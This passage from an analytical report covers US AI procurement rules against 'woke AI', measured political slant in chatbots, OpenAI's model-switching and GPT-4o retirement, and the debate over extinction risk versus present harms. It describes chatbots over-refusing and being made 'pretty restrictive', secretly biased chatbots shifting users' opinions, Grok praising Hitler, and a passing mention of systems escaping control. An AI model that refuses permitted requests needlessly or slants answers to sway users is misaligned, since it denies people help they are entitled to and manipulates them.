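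This is hard to defend as a description of the old institute. It had no power to regulate anyone, and the tests it published with its British counterpart in late 2024 covered abilities such as biology and hacking. Its replacement was to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission continued under the new name. But Carvao (2025) thought the name marked a real shift from long-term risk and accountability toward speed and global competition.

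Later events support both of them. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported in June that the president was asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. That is safety testing, regardless of the name of the body that does it. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them when the White House announced the order and accord in September.

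### The order against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, begins with three cases. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Another had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third had answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

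The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

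That last exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. A company can satisfy the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's question), specifications or test results. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately.

Its definition of DEI goes further. It includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which few people would defend, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about how well those concepts describe the world, and evidence can inform that debate, so a government that classes them as dogma in advance has taken a side.

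*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into guidance for agencies. It restated the second principle without the words "such as DEI", which made the principle sound more even-handed. Agencies must ask every vendor for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and tests, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask what the model's filters block and whether the model treats matched political prompts alike. Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves.

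The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, then tried to write the principles into contracts. Software companies replied that a language model produces probable answers, so no vendor could guarantee accuracy. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms with serious objections.

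The GSA conceded much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. And although the administration campaigned against hidden limits, it also requires vendors to tell the government within seven days if they substantially weaken a model's safety guardrails.

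In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon went back to the original language and gave its buyers templates for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Is a demand for neutrality a form of control?

The government has a good case as a customer. It can decide what to buy, and an agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions has good reason to want accurate answers without moralizing. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and sell to other customers.

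In practice, that separation may not hold. Training a large model is expensive, and a company that wants federal business may change the model it sells to the public instead of building another one for the government. The vaguer the standard, the more cautious the company will be. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" and worries that the term could become code for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still coerce a vendor, though he considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

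The government's treatment of Anthropic shows why this worry is reasonable. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions because it objected to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, neither of which has anything to do with diversity. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat. The "woke AI" order wasn't the legal basis for any of this, but Trump was clearly willing to apply the word "woke" to limits on his own government's use of AI.

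If a Democratic administration used the same clause to reserve the right to suspend any model that produced "unsolicited ideological content", and gave Christian nationalism as its example, most conservatives would call that censorship by contract. A fairer rule would name no ideology, publish its tests and let vendors appeal the results.

### How slanted people find chatbots

Conservatives have reason to see a left-leaning slant in AI models. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, including Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and seemed less slanted, and Republicans became slightly more interested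 in using them.

According to 商傳媒, a more recent test by *The Washington Post* covered about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and presented both sides 47% of the time, but it never gave only right-leaning arguments.

Results like these depend on the method. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models' answers to a popular political quiz changed substantially when the models could answer freely instead of choosing from a list. An accurate answer will also look partisan if the evidence favors one party's view, while a balanced answer will mislead, so the order's two principles can conflict. A model that gave both sides equal weight on whether vaccines cause autism would be neutral and wrong. Equal weight makes far more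 sense on whether abortion should be legal, because that question has no factual answer.

A chatbot's political slant matters because it can change users' opinions. Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political decisions with a chatbot, which was secretly biased to the left or right for some of them. Members of both parties moved toward the biased chatbot's position, even when it was the other party's. The study, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last.

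None of this shows that companies slant their models on purpose. A model learns from text people have written and from ratings of its answers, and either could push it left without anyone intending it. An outsider who sees only the answers can't distinguish that kind of slant from the result of deliberate choices like Google's.

### Specific rules and distant regulators

Many conservatives who hear censorship in the word "safety" support particular safety rules. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% of Republicans wanted AI safety rules even if development slowed, almost the same share as Americans overall. Republican politicians have also backed specific rules. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are machines and restricts the sale of users' data. That October, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and a Democrat proposed banning AI companions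 for minors.

These rules protect an identifiable victim from an identifiable harm without requiring anyone to decide which opinions are false. They are the kind of rule Vance accepted.

Conservatives are warier of the people who would write and enforce broader rules. But that wariness probably depends partly on who holds office, as Republicans' trust in federal information does. Some objections to regulators that seem principled may be objections to regulators from the other party.

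### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The complaint about paternalism has little to do with party politics. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model known for its warm, chatty style, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after an outcry. In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users had built their work around the model, and others regarded it as a companion. Lai found that losing the choice turned private disappointment into a campaign about rights.

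In late September, users noticed that another model was answering some of the messages they sent to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models, one message at a time, when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

Protesters replied that they were adults who had paid for a particular product. If they mentioned a parent's death or a bad week, OpenAI could switch them to a colder model with no obvious notice and no way to refuse. Many thought the company's real motive was to save money or protect itself from lawsuits.

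OpenAI had serious reasons for caution. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, but the company had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In November, seven more lawsuits against OpenAI cited GPT-4o. Four concerned people who had died by suicide. Three of them were adults, so a system that protected only children wouldn't have covered them.

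OpenAI estimated in October that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Finding them without disturbing anyone else is very difficult. If a detector caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would flag about 143 of the 150 at risk and about 999 others. Seven out of eight flagged users would not be in danger.

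The protesters could therefore be right that the system had misjudged most of them, and OpenAI could still be right to use it. If the system misses one suicidal user, that person may die, while a false alarm gives someone an unwanted answer. But this is a reason to make false alarms as painless as possible, which OpenAI did badly. Sam Altman conceded in October that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive", which made it less useful to many people with no mental health problems. He promised to relax the limits and repeated the company's principle of treating adults like adults.

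### Care, cost or legal caution

Philosophers generally call an act paternalistic if it interferes with people against their will for their own good. John Stuart Mill opposed most such interference, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he allowed a bystander to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows the danger, the choice is generally his. Mill didn't extend this freedom to children or to people who weren't in a state to judge for themselves.

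Switching models for someone in a suicidal crisis fits Mill's exception quite well. It fits much less well if the person is grieving, knows she is talking to a machine and likes how it talks. Refusing to help with a bomb protects other people, so it isn't paternalism.

The suspicion that OpenAI switched models to save money is hard to test because the company doesn't publish what each model costs to run. Reasoning models usually need more computation for each answer, so sending distressed users to one probably wouldn't save money. But some messages went to an ordinary version of GPT-5, which may have been cheaper to run than GPT-4o.

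The suspicion is stronger for GPT-4o's retirement. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which set off another round of protests. The company openly cited resources, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. The figure also made the protesters seem fewer than they were, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users was 2% of those who had the choice. The lawsuits gave OpenAI another motive, since it would have been awkward to keep selling a model that grieving families called defective. OpenAI could have had all these motives and still been right to retire the model.

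A company invites this suspicion when it presents legal caution as concern for the user. The models that Li and colleagues tested mostly gave ethical reasons for refusing and rarely cited company rules. Some of those reasons were no doubt the real ones. But a lawyer worried about liability might write the same filter as a designer worried about users, and the person refused hears only about the concern for users, which makes the company look better.

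### Refusals and what disclosure can fix

Users particularly dislike refusals on moral grounds. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won less often than refusals on technical grounds, and much less often than ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the request was plainly dangerous or illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked. In related work, Pasch and a colleague found that AI models acting as judges rated ethical refusals more favorably than people did, so a company that relies on such judges may underestimate how much its refusals annoy users.

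Joel Wester and colleagues (2024) compared styles of refusal in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*. Participants found a bare refusal the most frustrating and generally liked one that steered them toward something the chatbot could do. Chatbot Arena doesn't record its users' politics, so Pasch's results can't show whether Republicans resent refusals more than Democrats do. The findings about false headlines suggest they might, at least when the subject is political.

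Companies can answer the charge of hidden influence by disclosing how they steer their models. If Google had told users that it varied the people in its pictures, users could have objected to the policy without suspecting a plot. Elon Musk's company xAI published the instructions for its chatbot Grok, so when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, outsiders could find an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction but later mainly blamed others. Publishing a prompt also reveals little about the slant a model picked up in training.

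Disclosure helps less when someone objects to the limit itself. A GPT-4o user who was told "we have switched you to another model" would know what had happened but still be unable to switch back. She would also need the option to switch back, which OpenAI could safely have offered in most cases, such as when a user had only mentioned a bereavement. It couldn't sensibly have offered that option to someone who had just described a suicide plan.

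## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

The users who wanted GPT-4o back thought OpenAI worried too much about harm. Other critics think that AI companies and safety campaigners worry about the wrong harm. Their argument has three premises:

1. The public, journalists, legislators and funders have limited attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of that attention away from people whom AI is already harming.
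3. This suits AI companies, which would otherwise have to answer for those harms.

Talk of extinction can distract from present harm even if everyone who raises it is sincere. The complaint becomes a charge of manipulation only if companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from what they are doing now.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, raised this worry before ChatGPT was released. It became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023.

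### The reply to the pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk, who had founded an AI company earlier that month. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on large language models that Google had asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw.

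Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognize it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also thought the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing, and they listed three: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread oppressive stereotypes and polluted public information, and a few people were gaining too much power.

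They also complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine seem responsible for what its builders do. They wanted laws that would force companies to document their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce, and they wanted gig workers, artists and others affected by AI to have a say. The complaint about responsibility would hold even if people had enough attention for both extinction and present harm, because a company benefits whenever people blame "the AI" for a decision its managers made.

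Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whose work the Musk-backed campaign cited, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The statement was somewhat unfair to the letter. In the text reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories ask whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and say that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, which is close to Gebru's complaint about power. But they present job loss as a future choice and say much less about people already hurt by AI.

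### The ideas behind the warnings

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later criticized the intellectual roots of AI safety. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of several of these movements hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits. Effective altruists try to find ways to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

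In a 2024 article, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, comes from these ideas, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that it uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". They advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

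The history of an idea may help explain whose suffering its supporters tend to overlook, but it can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. The label "TESCREAL" also covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. Some of those who want a ban would agree with Gebru and Torres that nobody should build AGI.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more precise criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They object to the way longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. If 10¹⁵ people could live in the future, a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives on average, and hardly any reform for people alive today could compete. They add that the probabilities are only experts' personal judgments, so the arithmetic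 looks more exact than it is.

This is a good objection to longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If the chance is one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and many present harms would rank higher. The dispute therefore depends far more on the probability of extinction than on people's philosophical views.

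### Whom the distraction would suit

Loi and colleagues also explain why companies might prefer to discuss extinction. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it kills everyone. The risk therefore doesn't threaten this year's business, whereas a copyright suit or a discrimination law might.

This criticism fits vague warnings better than specific demands. The leading labs ignored a request to halt training for six months, which would have cost them money.

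People in the industry have also made the distraction charge. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who didn't want speculative predictions to crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time" to debate nothing but extinction. If talk of extinction reliably protected AI companies, it would be odd for two of their executives to complain about it. Both may have feared rules on advanced models more than rules on bias. A company can use talk of extinction to draw attention away from present harm, or the reverse, depending on which rules would cost it more.

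### What safety researchers answer

The simplest reply is that people can care about both extinction and present harm. The philosopher Huw Price makes this reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he criticizes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". But the reply depends on attention not being scarce, and a legislature's attention is scarce because it has a fixed number of working days.

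A better reply is that the same measures often address both kinds of harm. An essay in TIME gives the example of independent audits, which have exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch a system trying to escape human control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI helps spread so much false information that governments can't cooperate, they will be worse at handling a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

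Work on present harms only partly overlaps with work on extinction risk. Removing racist text from a model's training data may make the model fairer without making it easier to control, and a team that spends a year on one task can't spend that year on the other.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the distraction argument by splitting it into causal claims. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction attracts investment. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the alarm. Critics also say that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy debates. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long dominated such debates, usually by playing down the dangers.

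Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some distraction was possible. Their co-author Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, and the paper takes much of its evidence about attention from Grunewald.

### Two camps that distrust each other

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers suspect that wealthy, well-educated people fear extinction because it is the only AI disaster likely to reach them. They also accuse safety researchers of inventing probabilities and taking money and students away from urgent work. Safety researchers complain that their critics offer insults instead of arguments, and say that fixing bias while ignoring loss of control is like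 rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect the people involved, which suggests that the quarrel had become bitter.

They think the division into camps is mostly a caricature. Both sides want stronger regulation and think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and many people hold a mix of views. But they do identify one real disagreement. Most safety researchers think uncontrollable AI is possible if development continues, while most ethics researchers consider it very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future.

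After gathering his data on attention, Grunewald similarly concluded that the question of distraction wasn't very important, since people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. He is right that the two questions are connected. Some loss of attention to other harms may be justified if extinction is a serious possibility, but otherwise even a small loss is a waste. Still, people who disagree about the risk can find out whether other harms are losing attention.

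Some ethics researchers have asked safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. The concession is small, and a campaigner who made it openly would give a suspicious audience less reason to think something was being hidden.

### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3).

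Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

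The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability of seeing so large a change by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
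|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

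Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, though on a second, ten-point scale in Study 3 this effect was not significant after correction. In Study 1, it also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction distracted them from such harm.

Only the 0.42-point drop in Study 2 supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the threshold. Study 3, which was larger, found a slight rise. Its figures make a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

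This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers indifferent to bias or lost jobs. But participants can rate every danger highly, so their ratings can't show what they would drop if they had to choose. Editors and committees do have to choose, because front-page space and hearings are limited. Years of extinction stories might also have a different effect from a single reading. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise says the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

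### What the public and researchers worry about

Ordinary Americans don't seem to divide into the same camps as the researchers. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 and asked half of them to rate their agreement with several statements, including only one of two ethics statements, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI raises ethical concerns such as bias and loss of privacy | 1.4 |
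| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical concerns deserve attention over more speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should go faster | −0.3 |

People who agreed with one of the statements about risk tended to agree with the others. Even those who wanted to put ethics ahead of speculative harms were more likely than others to say that AI posed significant danger, although the two statements seem to conflict. This can't be mainly because some respondents agree with almost anything a pollster reads out, since people who agreed with the warnings tended to reject faster development.

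The ethics statement was also more popular without the comparison. Campaigners against present harms who attack talk of extinction may therefore lose support from people who worry about both.

The answers had hardly changed since the group's previous survey, in the summer of 2024. Both surveys came well before the warnings of September 2026, so they can't show whether those warnings drew attention away from present harms.

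AI researchers mostly worry about practical harms too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% is a little misleading, because the team counted several related worries separately. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, superintelligent or sentient AI in 2.0%, unspecified safety fears in 1.6%, and humans losing their power to act in 1.0%. An answer could fall into up to three categories, so the combined share is between 4% and 12%, which is still a small minority.

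The other researchers don't necessarily dismiss the danger either. Most of the AI experts in the survey described earlier thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and a person can hold that view without putting those risks first.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers with the British public, using an official survey from 2023. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers.

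The researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024, long before AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and about three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to opinion inside the leading AI companies, where many employees now reportedly fear their own unreleased models.

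### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

News coverage offers some evidence about institutions' decisions, which are harder to measure than readers' concern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 news articles about AI's negative effects from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception appeared in 50.6% of the articles, legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.2%.

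That is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction dominated the news. But environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of articles, so people who worry about how much water and energy data centers use have more reason than most to feel ignored. The percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the articles and often disagreed with the human coders. They also don't distinguish a front-page story from a passing mention, or show what journalists would have written about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

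*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that left-leaning American outlets tended to discuss AI safety as a matter of systems that fail or have weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about mass harm and extinction. The two audiences may therefore think of different dangers when they hear that AI is unsafe.

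Grunewald, who works in AI governance and says he is closer to the safety camp, looked for signs of distraction after the warnings of spring 2023. He found that prominent ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings. He also used Google search data to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero, but it was positive for the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter, and negative for copyright. He admits that his statistical model probably leaves out other causes.

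His figures on funding are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Gebru's institute also received a larger yearly grant than before. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

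Safety still had far more money, with Loi and colleagues putting spending by its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million. But this imbalance doesn't show that safety diverted money from work on present harm, because donors who gave out of fear of catastrophe probably wouldn't have given to Gebru's institute instead. Diversion is more plausible when the money buys access to people with limited time. Open Philanthropy's fellowship program placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he helped lead the Senate's work on AI, but nobody has shown what he would have done differently without the fellow.

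The evidence that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harm is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald counts this as some evidence that such talk crowds out present harm, though he thinks an international summit has good reason to concentrate on global dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, and adds that both sides of this debate neglect poorer countries.

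Both governments have since given less attention to present harms, but talk of extinction is hard to blame for that in the United States. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration scorned safety talk as much as efforts to correct bias. Britain supports the critics' charge better, because its renamed AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit but kept the most extreme risks.

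## How wording and messenger change the response

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe without making them discount present harms. Campaigners also want to know whether a different name, subject or speaker would win over people who now hear a sales pitch. Several groups have tested this, mostly on Americans and mostly by asking which messages people prefer.

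### What people make of the names

Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies of the names and descriptions that effective altruists use for their causes. In one, about 1,400 American adults rated how much they liked movements that put resources into various causes. Each person saw one of two randomly assigned descriptions of each cause, so about 700 people saw each version. The moderate description of work on AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The other mentioned threats from AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

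People generally liked the moderate descriptions better. The gap was large for factory farming but absent for pandemics, even though the stronger pandemic description also warned of "the destruction of humanity". So mentioning human destruction doesn't always put people off. They may accept such a warning more easily when it concerns a danger they have lived through. Only the moderate AI description offered a remedy, so the two AI descriptions differed in more than the word "extinction".

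Another pilot showed about 2,100 American adults either names alone, descriptions alone or both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in every version, and "longtermism" did badly. Most names scored lower without a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers. An unfamiliar term probably puzzles people more often than it makes them hostile.

In the remaining pilot, about 1,200 British adults saw names, including "AI safety", together with descriptions. "AI safety" was one of the three best-liked items, along with pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction, and ranked slightly ahead of action on climate change. It was also one of the two subjects people most wanted to learn about. Longtermism came last, and Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would choose even the next-lowest item over it. The term "AI safety" evidently doesn't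 repel people when it is explained and no company is attached to it.

These results weren't obvious beforehand. Rethink Priorities had let people bet on six of the comparisons on Manifold, a prediction website. Bettors gave "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating "AI safety", but it didn't. Their odds implied about four correct predictions out of six, but they got two. This is a reason to test messages instead of trusting instinct. However, Rethink Priorities warned against relying much on pilots this small, and a different description might have changed the ranking.

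No experiment seems to have compared reactions to the same statement worded with "safe", "ethical", "responsible" and "trustworthy". The closest is *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025), in which 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" in cars, then judged three scenarios and answered eight questions about the technology. The label made no clear difference to whom people blamed, how confident they would feel as drivers, or how much they accepted the technology overall.

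The "trustworthy" group agreed more often that the technology would be easy to learn and that it cared about people's well-being. The result on ease of learning only just passed the usual 5% threshold, and with eight independent questions, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). The result on caring is firmer, but that group had read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. The label had no clear effect on whether participants thought the technology would abuse its advantage over users, which was the question closest to manipulation.

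### Jobs and children against extinction

The subject of a warning seems to matter more than its label. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

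Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

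Forced choices like these stop people from calling everything important, but they show only how messages rank against one another. One theme must come last, even if all six persuade people. Everyone in the survey saw messages, so it can't show whether the extinction messages increased concern, reduced it or had no effect. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

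Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death. Their survey didn't test this, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better even though they also concern mass death, which counts against the explanation. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. There is also reason to be cautious about the success of the jobs messages. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

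The paper is also an example of what suspicious audiences fear. It was written by people who work for campaigning and policy groups and think the evidence points to a danger of extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because those subjects can create public demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. A campaigner who cares about all these harms can do this honestly. But one who cares only about extinction, and talks to parents about chatbots because extinction doesn't persuade them, is giving reasons that aren't her own, which fails Dowding's test for honest persuasion.

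They also note that a vivid story, such as a teenager's suicide, leads people to think such cases are more common than they may be. They still consider these stories useful for raising the issue, "regardless of how common they may be". If messages are tested only for how compelling they are, the campaigner with the frightening true example has no reason to say how common such cases are.

### Longer texts move people more

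The 2021 research note *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested messages on a national sample, though each was only one sentence long and gave people little information. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read that it could improve lives, 55% among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

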